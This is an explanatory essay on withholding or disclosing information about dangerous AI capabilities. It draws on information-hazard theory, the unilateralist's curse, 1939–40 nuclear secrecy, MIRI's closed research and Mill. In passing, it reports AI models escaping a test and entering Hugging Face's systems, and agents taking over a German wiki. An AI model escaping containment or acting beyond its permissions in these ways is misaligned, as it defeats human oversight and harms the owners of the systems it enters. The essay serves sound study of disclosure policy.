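# Should information about dangerous AI capabilities be withheld?

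## What can be withheld, and from whom

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, partly to check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. When a model has such an ability, the developer has to decide what to disclose, to whom and when. Other people would want this information, some to protect themselves and some to do harm. The argument over withholding such information began before AI, among nuclear physicists, biologists and computer-security researchers, and much of what people now say about AI comes from those fields.

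Most of this knowledge is dual use, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm. A model that finds flaws in a web browser can find them for the company that repairs the browser or for a thief. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for warning the US government early about such abilities, starts from the premise that advanced systems may threaten public safety but may also help society defend itself, including against other AI. Hiding the knowledge therefore also deprives people who could have used it for defence.

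Withholding something means keeping it from some or all people, temporarily or permanently, and it rarely involves a single decision. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, chose not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, but it disclosed the decision and the reason for it. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems said in a public statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for doing only what it had permission to do.

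### Seven things a developer can keep back

The information a developer holds about a dangerous capability has at least seven separate parts, and the developer can publish some of them while withholding the rest.

The smallest thing that can be withheld is the fact that a capability exists. A capability finding is a statement of what an AI system can do, and it may be only a sentence long. The finding can be public even if the system is unreleased. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, citing the news site Axios, described a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who had used an unreleased version of its model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the prime numbers. Whether or not other mathematicians accept the proof, outsiders could now guess roughly how capable the model was, though they still could not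 use it.

Detailed test results include scores for each task, the conditions of each test, and records of what the model did. Developers usually publish some of this in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The test methods are more sensitive than the scores. A model may at first refuse or fail a dangerous task, so testers look for ways to draw the ability out, and a description of what worked would help anyone with access to a similar model do the same. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as a matter of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out *more* dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), which is about AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models), raises the same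 concern. Sharing detailed methods would let more countries run the tests, but a leak would help malicious people draw out the abilities being tested for.

A company can also withhold how it built the model, including what training data it used. Outside testers want to know about the data because it is a clue to what the model may have learned. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a scale of openness about data. A company that puts security first might give testers only a general description and a list of topics left out of the data, while one that puts accurate tests first might share a detailed breakdown of its datasets, with examples.

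A developer can also withhold a model's weights while still giving people access to the model. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, including its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them once they are available for anyone to download. With access alone, users can send requests to a model that stays on the developer's own machines. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, a history of models that their makers judged too dangerous to release, mentions that OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an online interface, whereas Meta released its LLaMA models openly. OpenAI could therefore refuse a request to GPT-3 or close an account, but Meta could not block the use of a LLaMA copy on somebody else's computer.

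A developer can also reserve a model for its own use. According to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, another account of the Axios report, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to keep their most advanced models internal or to give access only to a limited group of business and research users. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and an incident in July 2026 supports this. Several OpenAI models broke out of a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later wrote that an internal-only research model had been the main driver. Withholding access guards against misuse by outsiders but does little to stop a model from causing harm during internal use.

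The sixth thing is whatever the model has found, such as a particular software flaw or a working recipe for something harmful. These findings can outlast any decision about the model. A developer that withholds the model may still have a long list of flaws in other people's software, and someone has to be told about each flaw before it can be repaired.

The last kind of information is the incident report, which describes how a model behaved on a particular day when something went wrong. It may contain no instructions that an attacker could use, but it may well embarrass the developer, which gives the developer a motive for silence unrelated to attackers. That motive is worth keeping in mind whenever a company cites safety as its reason for saying little.

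### From full publication to silence

For each of these seven things there are several choices between telling everybody and telling nobody. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arranges the choices for researchers as a ladder with four levels:

- full publication of code, results, the apparatus of the test and the data, so far as the law allows;
- publication with redactions, where the researchers cut out the dangerous parts (attack details, for instance) and record why;
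- controlled access, where vetted outsiders see the sensitive material under agreed terms;
- delayed release, where the researchers announce at once that the material exists and why they are holding it, and publish it when the risk has fallen or a remedy exists.

The levels are not neatly ordered by secrecy. A delayed release is supposed to end in publication, while controlled access may continue indefinitely. More importantly, none of the levels allows complete silence. Even for material he would lock away, Navaie wants the public record to show that a restriction exists and the basic reason for it.

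Controlled access requires deciding who receives the information. The recipients may be outside testers, such as the independent evaluators to whom OpenAI has given early versions of its models since GPT-4. They may also be people who can respond to a threat. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a central coordinator that would collect evidence of worrying abilities and pass the noteworthy reports to defenders, giving them as much time as possible to respond. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on estimating risks from AI, records support for sharing high-level conclusions widely and reserving detailed scenarios and figures for trusted technical bodies. Some participants also wanted different bodies to receive different threat models according to their security clearance or legal mandate. The report also notes that without protection from legal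 liability, a company may have good reason to suppress what it knows, even from recipients everyone would agree on.

Delayed disclosure deserves some suspicion, because outsiders can't distinguish it from permanent silence until it ends. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) wrote thousands of posts on a dormant German wiki. The company told the public nothing until outside researchers published a reconstruction in September. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI said it had treated misalignment (behaviour at odds with a model's goals, instructions or safety limits) as a research matter, to be written up in places such as system cards. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that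 the company's leadership had known for weeks. It also notes that the European code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that the wiki incident does not fit either category cleanly.

About ten days later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six new incident reports. The company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, partly because it had often waited to collect several cases into one report. It now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a little more investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no fixed date for complex cases, which could easily be the ones outsiders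 most want to hear about. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after the fact, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### What an information hazard is

The standard vocabulary for this subject comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sets aside the harm that false information can do.

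This definition requires only a risk of harm. A post written for Convergence Analysis, a research group, stresses that information can be hazardous even if no harm follows, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology counts even if the technology turns out to be safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the post suggests the weaker phrase "potential information hazard", and it advises against applying the label to all of biology. The same caution applies to AI research, because most of it gives no one a weapon.

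Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form in which the information is communicated. Three of these forms matter most for AI. The AI examples here are illustrations and do not come from Bostrom.

A data hazard is a risk created by releasing specific, detailed data. Nick Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The weights of a model that is good at hacking would be another, since anyone who copies them also gets that ability.

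A general idea can be an idea hazard even without such detail. A well-prepared team may need only the general idea of using fission to make a bomb, and sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to attempt it. Suppose a developer announces that its model can find serious flaws in web browsers without human help. Even if the announcement reveals no flaws or code, it tells a rival or a criminal group that building such a model would probably be worth the effort.

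An attention hazard can arise from facts that are already public. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm, and anyone who points to the most promising few shortens that search. A system card that ranked a model's dangerous abilities by strength would do this even if every ability were common knowledge. Secrecy does not reliably avoid the problem, because clumsy suppression also draws attention. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

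This catalogue lists ways in which information can do harm, but it does not argue for secrecy. Bostrom says expressly that he does not try to determine how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. In many cases, he writes, the best response is to do nothing, because the dangers of ignorance are often greater than those of knowledge. Sometimes the harm comes from partial information, and publishing more would remedy it. He closes with two opposed policies and does not choose between them. One would slow or even impede some fields of knowledge, and the other would stay loyal to free inquiry despite the harm it can do. He adds that perhaps the strongest reason for refusing all exceptions to openness is itself an information hazard, namely that habits of truth-telling are fragile and convenient exceptions could weaken them.

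### Four positions and two principles

People disagree about the questions Bostrom leaves open, and most hold one of four positions. Some hold that whoever has dangerous information should keep it from the public, because publication can't be undone and a single malicious reader may be enough to cause harm. Others want the information to be broadly available because systems become more robust when independent researchers can examine them, an argument that *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) takes from computer security. A third group rejects any general rule and would judge each item by whether it helps attackers or defenders more. The fourth would tell everyone about the danger but restrict the instructions, code, weights or access that let someone act on it.

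Much of the confusion among these camps comes from two different principles that are both called caution. The strong principle is to withhold anything that poses a risk. The weak principle is to withhold something when the expected harm of publishing it exceeds the expected benefit, or when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the probability that publication leads to some harm, *H* is the size of that harm and *B* is the expected benefit.

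Suppose a published test result has a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling an attack that would cost £100 million, so the expected harm is £100,000. If publication would also prompt repairs worth £1 million, the weak principle favours publishing and the strong principle forbids it. If the chance of an attack were instead one in fifty, the expected harm would be £2 million and both principles would oppose publication. The decision under the weak principle therefore depends almost entirely on the estimates, which for AI are often little better than guesses.

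The strong principle avoids the guessing, but it is very hard to follow. Information hazards are, in Bostrom's words, "ubiquitous, potentially serious, and often non-obvious", so a rule against every one of them would rule out most science and many safety warnings. It also leaves out the risk that silence about a flaw will leave people exposed to it. A defender of the strong principle could reply that it is meant only for catastrophes, where *H* is so large that even a tiny *p* outweighs any ordinary benefit. That is a serious argument, but it depends on the size of *H*, so anyone who makes it has already accepted the weak principle.

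*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), which covers research on whether AI systems could have experiences, is a fair example of the weak principle. It accepts that some research is too hazardous to do at all, citing the ban on certain biological weapons work. But it argues that research on AI consciousness may be worth doing even though some of the results would be hazardous, partly because researchers could limit the sensitive ones to vetted experts and authorities and share the rest. In the formula, having fewer readers lowers *p*, and if the vetted experts are the people who would have made good use of the result anyway, much of *B* remains.

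## The case for withholding dangerous information

Most people who favour withholding accept the weak principle. They argue that whoever estimates the harms and benefits will tend to err towards publishing, and that publishing by mistake does more harm than withholding by mistake. They give several independent reasons for this.

### Publication cannot be reversed

Researchers who withhold a finding can still publish it later, but they can't undo publication. Scientists published the smallpox genome in the 1990s, and they couldn't remove every copy if they later changed their minds.

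This gives waiting a value of its own, which the formula *p* × *H* > *B* leaves out. Suppose a laboratory has a finding that is probably harmless. There is a 90% chance that publication would bring a benefit worth £4 million, and a 10% chance of net damage of £20 million. The expected value of publishing today is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20, or £1.6 million, so the weak principle favours publishing. Now suppose that the laboratory would know in a year which case it is in, and that the delay would reduce the benefit by £1 million. If it waits, it will publish only in the harmless case, and the expected value is 0.9 × 3, or £2.7 million, which is £1.1 million more than publishing today.

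The result depends on the laboratory learning something during the year, because otherwise the delay would have only drawbacks.

Withholding information is not perfectly reversible either. A warning about a weakness in a programming language is most useful before people have written decades of software in that language. A secret may also leak, or someone else may make the same discovery, and then the original holder can no longer choose whether to disclose it. The argument for withholding is therefore strongest for findings that few others will soon reach and that defenders can use just as well later.

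A more radical version of the argument is that the safest way to keep dangerous knowledge from an enemy may be to delay discovering it. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom points out that a country's military research also supplies its rivals, who copy what they see or steal. He suggests that secrecy may protect a lead of at most about one generation of weapons. If so, a country with a comfortable lead gains little by hurrying, because faster research only gives both sides more destructive weapons sooner.

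### The size of the worst outcome

*The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world first acquires far stronger preventive policing and global governance.

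Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. In reality they need scarce materials and a large industrial effort, so only states have built them. *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, an Aeon essay by Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe, therefore counts them as a grey ball. But nobody knew beforehand that physics would make them so difficult to build. If a single person could have made one from common materials, publishing the method would have been a catastrophe, however many readers had good intentions. Bostrom's example of a future technology that might pose this danger is do-it-yourself biology, if its tools became good enough for anybody with basic training to kill millions.

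The risk from dangerous information depends heavily on how many people can act on it. Suppose that one adult in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction if it were easy to make. If only a thousand specialists know how to make one, the chance that any of them would use it is about 0.1%. If ten million people know how, the expected number who would use it is ten. A policy that keeps the knowledge among the thousand would prevent nearly all of this expected misuse, even if it didn't improve anyone's character or catch any criminals.

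Bostrom and van der Merwe call the hypothesis an open question, but say it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, poison, germs or computer intrusion. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy.

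Hanson's demand for data is fair where people can count attacks and casualties, but it is harder to say what data could settle the matter for a weapon nobody has invented yet. This protects Bostrom's hypothesis from refutation, which should make its supporters a little uncomfortable. Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports secrecy only as a way to gain time, because other people will keep inventing things and could make the same discovery. Bostrom's own remedy is much more policing and global governance, possibly including ubiquitous surveillance, which many people would consider worse than the risk.

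### The unilateralist's curse

Dangerous findings may be released too often even if everyone who holds them is careful and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any of many people can act alone, because a misjudgment by the most optimistic of them is enough for the act to happen.

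Their model starts with *N* people who all hold the same finding. Let *V* be the true value of publishing it, counting everybody's interests, and suppose that *V* is negative, so that nobody should publish. Nobody knows *V*. Each person forms an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. A given person therefore publishes by mistake when the error is larger than −*V*. Call the probability of that *p* (a different *p* from the one in the weak principle). The probability that one person rightly holds back is 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, the probability that all *N* people hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The probability that at least one of them publishes is whatever remains:

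*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose ten researchers know of a dangerous method, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With fifty researchers, it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Publication is this likely even if none of them is selfish or biased towards publishing.

The same thing happens at auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. If bidders' estimates of an item's value are right on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and pays too much. A group's average judgement tends to improve as the group grows, but its most extreme judgement gets further from the truth, and in both cases the most extreme judgement decides the outcome. Outside science, Bostrom and colleagues mention Thomas Austin, a grazier who expected little harm when he brought a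 dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't.

The 40% figure assumes that the ten researchers make errors independently. If they all read the same mistaken risk assessment, they will tend to be wrong together, and the probability of publication falls back towards 5%. Colleagues who share training and sources are probably somewhere between these two cases, so 40% is an upper estimate for them, though publication is still more likely than with a single researcher.

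### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a person who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe several ways to do this.

The most obvious solution is for the people who hold a finding to discuss it, since they may agree on whether to release it once they pool their evidence. But they may not know who else has the finding, and discussing dangerous information may itself spread it.

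A person can also correct for the curse without talking to anybody. They can ask what the finding is probably worth if everyone else has looked at it and decided against publishing, since only then does their own decision change anything. Sensible bidders at an auction make the same correction when they bid below their own estimates. In one version of the model, where the value of publishing and the errors in judging it vary equally widely, a person acting alone should publish whenever their estimate is above zero. The best threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four, which is as large as the typical error. In the simpler example above, ten researchers who wanted to keep the group's risk at 5% would each have to cut their own chance of error from 5% to about 0.5%.

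Few people can do such calculations about real decisions, so Bostrom and colleagues also offer a moral rule, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". People may go on believing that publication would be good, but they leave the decision to the group. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the curse, because only one person's errors then matter. A majority vote is better, because if ten researchers each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that six or more are wrong is about three in a million. Where no vote is possible, a person can imagine one and publish only if most of the others would agree.

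It is unclear who should vote on whether to publish. The people able to publish may be unusually optimistic, since those who thought the work dangerous may have stayed out of the field. The public will bear the consequences, but people can't vote on whether to release a secret without learning it.

*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, a post on a discussion forum, proposes a narrower rule of the same kind, that AI safety researchers should keep quiet about anything a colleague considers hazardous, even if the colleague seems to be wrong. The rule concerns information that is harmless for one person to know but dangerous if it becomes widely known, such as an insight into making AI more capable. Researchers disagree sharply about what the dangers are, and the view nearest the truth may look absurd to most of them. If they all felt free to repeat whatever they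 themselves considered harmless, dangerous ideas would get out, or people would confide only in those who already agreed with them.

This would be unworkable without limits. The post gives the example of a stranger who insists that nobody ever mention birds. It therefore allows people to discuss anything they already knew or later discovered independently. One reader asked why he should have to keep quiet about Alice's research because Bob, who had nothing to do with it, was worried. The reply clarified that only the person who gave him the information could bind him to silence. Another commenter suggested a time limit, so that someone who would have found the idea a week later would have to keep quiet for only that week.

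That leaves a rule close to an ordinary promise of confidentiality, which is much easier to defend than general deference. The promise makes consulting a colleague about a worrying result safer, without giving the colleague power over what other people find for themselves.

### The physicists' secret, 1939–40

The best historical case for withholding comes from physicists who censored themselves before any government made them. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 article in *Physics Today*, reconstructs the story from letters, cables and interviews.

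In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had escaped Nazi persecution, began to worry that a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off others, might make an enormous bomb possible. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists found the idea alien. In January 1939 he learned that scientists had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits.

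Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions.

In March 1939, as German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, the Columbia physicists confirmed that fission released neutrons, about two per split. Szilard and Edward Teller argued for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority. Under their plan, authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in cooperating countries would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington.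 Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, also agreed, although he doubted the secret could be kept.

The plan failed because one team, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, refused to withhold its estimate of how many neutrons fission releases. It had already published the fact that fission releases them. Smyth's official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the refusal to a single letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and feared losing credit and funding. His group also thought a bomb was many years away, since nobody had yet seriously considered the materials that would make one feasible.

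The Paris estimate appeared on 22 April. According to Weart, it prompted a British physicist to warn his government and several German physicists to write to theirs, and official research followed in both countries. This is close to the situation in the model, except that Joliot's group also had something to gain by publishing first, whereas everyone in the model cares only about the common good.

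The second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting the element later named plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made it a promising material for a reactor. But George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi did.

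In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process Turner had described, apparently without realizing what it meant for fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks, American fission research had largely disappeared from the journals. The government took no part in the arrangement.

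Several conditions helped Breit control publication. France was falling to the German army, so the danger was no longer hypothetical. Almost all important American physics papers went through one journal, which made control unusually easy. Breit also assured authors that he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates, so they would not lose credit. Such assurances could be kept, as when Glenn Seaborg's group submitted letters on its discovery of plutonium and saw the details published after the war, according to a review in Inference (2021) of a history of nuclear secrecy.

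Historians disagree about what this secrecy achieved. Weart's boldest suggestion is that the course of the war might conceivably have been different if Fermi had published his carbon measurement. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), after translating the German reports and recalculating the results. They conclude that the graphite (a form of carbon) the Germans tested really was impractical. It was less pure than any Fermi's group considered for its reactor. A German physicist had detected the impurities by April 1941, and the army knew about them when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but it still judged that purer carbon was practically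 impossible to produce. Germany was also desperately short of the coke used to make graphite, because its steel industry needed it.

Park and colleagues also think that Fermi's 1940 figure was almost certainly due to experimental error. The German physicist Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same figure from theory, so publication would at most have confirmed a number the Germans already had. A manager at the firm that made the German graphite claimed in 1947 that it could have supplied a small, purer quantity in 1940, which leaves some room for Weart's version. But on this evidence, keeping the carbon result secret probably made little difference. The physicist Klaus Gottstein explains the German failure more broadly, saying that the work had shown a bomb would be too expensive and too slow to help win the war.

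Weart thinks Turner's paper could have given the Germans an essential clue, and the argument over graphite does not settle the value of withholding it. Nor does that argument refute the claim that the Paris estimate did damage, though German scientists had helped discover fission and might well have approached their government anyway. The episode is good evidence that scientists can keep a dangerous secret for a while under extreme conditions, but much weaker evidence that the secret changed the war.

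### MIRI's closed research

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI under human control, adopted a policy that its *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) calls "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. This reversed the usual practice in science, where researchers publish a result unless there is a reason to withhold it.

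The main worry was that an insight meant to make AI safer might also make it more powerful, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would. MIRI compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic, a method of tracking errors in a calculation, makes results more reliable without making computers faster, and MIRI would gladly publish a safety idea like that. Probability theory can't classify pictures by itself, but it was central to developing the machine learning that can. If MIRI's ideas were more like probability theory, publishing them widely might do harm many years later.

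MIRI also kept research private to make its own work easier, not only to keep it from dangerous readers. Its researchers said they avoided whole lines of thought in case the results proved hazardous, and thought more freely in closed meetings where nobody expected to publish. Writing for outsiders also took time, and MIRI doubted that its half-finished ideas would help them much. These are the researchers' own reports, and outsiders could not easily compare the secret work with what open work would have produced.

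MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders, help people working on similar problems and show donors that the work deserved funding. Late publication would also leave others less time to build on the results, and someone might waste effort rediscovering them. MIRI judged these drawbacks acceptable in 2018 because it had more money than before and had decided to leave outreach to others. Secrecy is harder for a young researcher who needs publications to get a job. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has criticised secrecy norms in the field more generally.

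### What survives, and the reverse curse

None of this justifies the strong principle. If an idea is too risky to publish because it contributes remotely to dangerous AI, mathematicians should have withheld probability theory. Fission research raises the same problem. Weart's chain of discoveries leading to the bomb begins in 1934 with artificial radioactivity, which also gave medicine many of its radioactive tracers. A physicist following the strong principle would have had to stop there, years before anyone knew that uranium could split.

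The strong principle can also forbid both publishing and withholding, because it requires avoiding every risk. The Paris estimate alerted British officials as well as German ones, so publishing it risked helping Germany, while withholding it risked leaving Britain unprepared.

The remaining arguments correct the weak principle. A person deciding whether to publish should count the value of waiting if they are likely to learn something in the meantime. They should also give real weight to a small chance of mass death, and be suspicious of their own confidence when many others hold the same finding and have kept quiet. Together, these corrections make a good case for delay and consultation when a finding could enable many more people to cause mass destruction, but a much weaker case for withholding an ordinary test result that many laboratories could reproduce next month.

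Consultation also needs care, because the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block publication. Suppose a finding would do more good than harm, but publishing it requires the consent of ten people. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 40%, and with fifty people it is about 92%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a form of the same problem, and their example is the veto held by each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A rule that no one may publish what any colleague considers hazardous would therefore replace a bias towards publication with an equally strong bias towards silence. A majority vote guards against both biases, which is a good reason to prefer it to a veto.

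Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to count against their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their argument, cites this record as evidence that acting alone has usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that earlier scholars were so deferential that the curse pushed them towards the right amount of independence, whereas modern science rewards originality and may need more restraint.

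That last suggestion is plausible for scientists competing to publish first, but less convincing for a company deciding whether to report a dangerous ability in its own product. If safety staff, lawyers and executives must all approve the report, any of them can stop it, and some may be worried about embarrassment or liability rather than attackers. Outsiders would probably never learn what was withheld, so they could not tell the company that it had been too cautious.

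## The case for keeping information broadly knowable

Nobody can correct a decision they don't know about. John Stuart Mill based the best-known defence of free discussion, in *On Liberty* (1859), on a similar idea. He was defending people with unpopular opinions about religion and morals, so applying his argument to a dangerous test result takes some care.

### Mill on suppression

Mill thinks that silencing an opinion harms everyone who might have heard it. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct a mistake, and if it is false, they lose the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from seeing it challenged. He calls all silencing of discussion "an assumption of infallibility", because whoever suppresses an opinion is sure that it is false, and people have often been sure and wrong.

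Mill anticipates the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars without being certain that they are right, so they should also be free to suppress what they sincerely think is dangerous. He answers that people can reasonably act on a belief when others have had every chance to refute it and have failed. Suppressing the opposition removes that reason to trust the belief. He notes that even the Catholic Church hears a "devil's advocate" before it declares anyone a saint.

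Mill also considers the argument that an opinion should be suppressed because it is harmful, whether or not it is false. The argument for withholding information hazards is of this kind, since they are true by definition. A laboratory withholds a recipe for a poison because publishing it would do harm, not because the recipe is wrong. Some of Mill's contemporaries similarly wanted to protect certain beliefs because they were useful to society, whether or not they were true. He replied that the usefulness of a belief is itself a matter of opinion, and that judging an opinion harmful requires an infallible judge just as much as judging it false.

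An estimate of a dangerous finding's harms and benefits is an opinion that others can dispute. If a laboratory withholds both the finding and its reasons for worrying, no outsider can point out that the method doesn't work, or that textbooks have described it for years. Fermi's carbon measurement of 1940 is a possible example. If Park and colleagues are right that his figure was almost certainly an experimental error, keeping it out of the journals also kept it from physicists who might have noticed the mistake.

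Mill was defending opinions, though, and he says actions should not be as free. Even an opinion can lose its protection. In his example, a newspaper should be free to print that corn-dealers starve the poor, but a speaker who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house may deserve punishment.

Mill's discussion of poisons is closer to the present subject, because poisons are dual use. He thinks the state would be right to ban them if people bought them only to commit murder, but people also need them for useful purposes. He would allow the law to require a warning label, since any buyer would want to know that the bottle is dangerous. He opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He would rather have the seller record who bought what, how much and for what stated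 purpose. This would inconvenience honest buyers very little and make it harder for a murderer to escape detection.

So Mill would tell everybody about the danger and keep track of who obtains the means. His register has limits that he had no reason to consider. Fear of being caught does little to deter someone who doesn't expect to survive. The register also records only each sale, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights can pass copies to people who never signed it. But his warning about prevention still applies. He thought governments were far more likely to abuse the power to prevent crime than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

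Opinions and recipes can also be hard to separate. "This model can help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen" is an opinion in Mill's sense, but a sceptic may need to see the test questions, and perhaps the model's answers, to refute it. Mill's argument gives critics a good claim to that evidence, but it doesn't determine how many of them must see the dangerous part.

### Millidge on secrecy among AI safety researchers

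The AI researcher Beren Millidge at first favoured keeping ideas secret in AI safety, but he changed his mind after seeing what happened when people did so. In 2023 he described what he had seen.

Millidge's main complaint is that someone with a supposedly dangerous idea gets too little feedback on it. They can't ask outsiders, who may be the ones who know that the idea has an obvious flaw. They often don't search the published research, because doing so is tedious and seems pointless for an idea they don't mean to pursue. They usually don't run the experiment either, because colleagues may disapprove of work that makes AI more capable. Millidge says he has many times heard people hint at an alarming secret, and later found that they had reinvented a published method with a mixed record. Failed experiments rarely reach the journals, so several doctoral students may have already tried and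 abandoned an idea that looks new.

Secrecy can also bring status. A person who claims to hold a dangerous idea implies that the idea is powerful and that they are responsible enough to withhold it, and nobody can disprove this without seeing the idea. Millidge compares this to a market where no one can bet against an overpriced share. Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a sign of rank, and leaders can justify decisions with reasons they say they can't share. Millidge thinks most of this happens without bad intentions, though a cynical manager could use the same excuse to isolate staff or threaten whistleblowers.

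He doubts that a small circle of trusted insiders could supply the missing criticism. They would soon have more ideas than they could judge, and most of the people who will make progress in a young field are not yet in the circle. If new results had been restricted to the machine-learning experts of 2012, he argues, most of the field's later contributors could never have joined it. Meanwhile, researchers working to make AI more capable share results freely, so secrecy among safety researchers mostly slows safety research.

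Millidge would accept a claim that an idea is hazardous only where there is strong evidence for it and four conditions hold:

- the idea advances AI capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference;
- it works on real systems at large scale;
- machine-learning researchers don't already know about it;
- it helps capabilities alone and has no implications for safety.

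He accepts some secrecy. He thinks someone who discovers a completely new technique that makes training a hundred times faster should generally not share it.

This is one researcher's account of what he saw, and he does not say how many secret ideas turned out to be worthless. Millidge's conditions also reverse MIRI's default of secrecy, which was meant partly for abstract ideas whose importance might become clear only years later. Such an idea would not meet the second condition until somebody had built a large system with it, and by then it would probably be too late to withhold it.

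The conditions suit ideas for making AI more capable, where releasing one by mistake usually speeds up progress somewhat. They would be a poor test for a method of making a pathogen, because somebody would have to try the method to get strong evidence that it worked.

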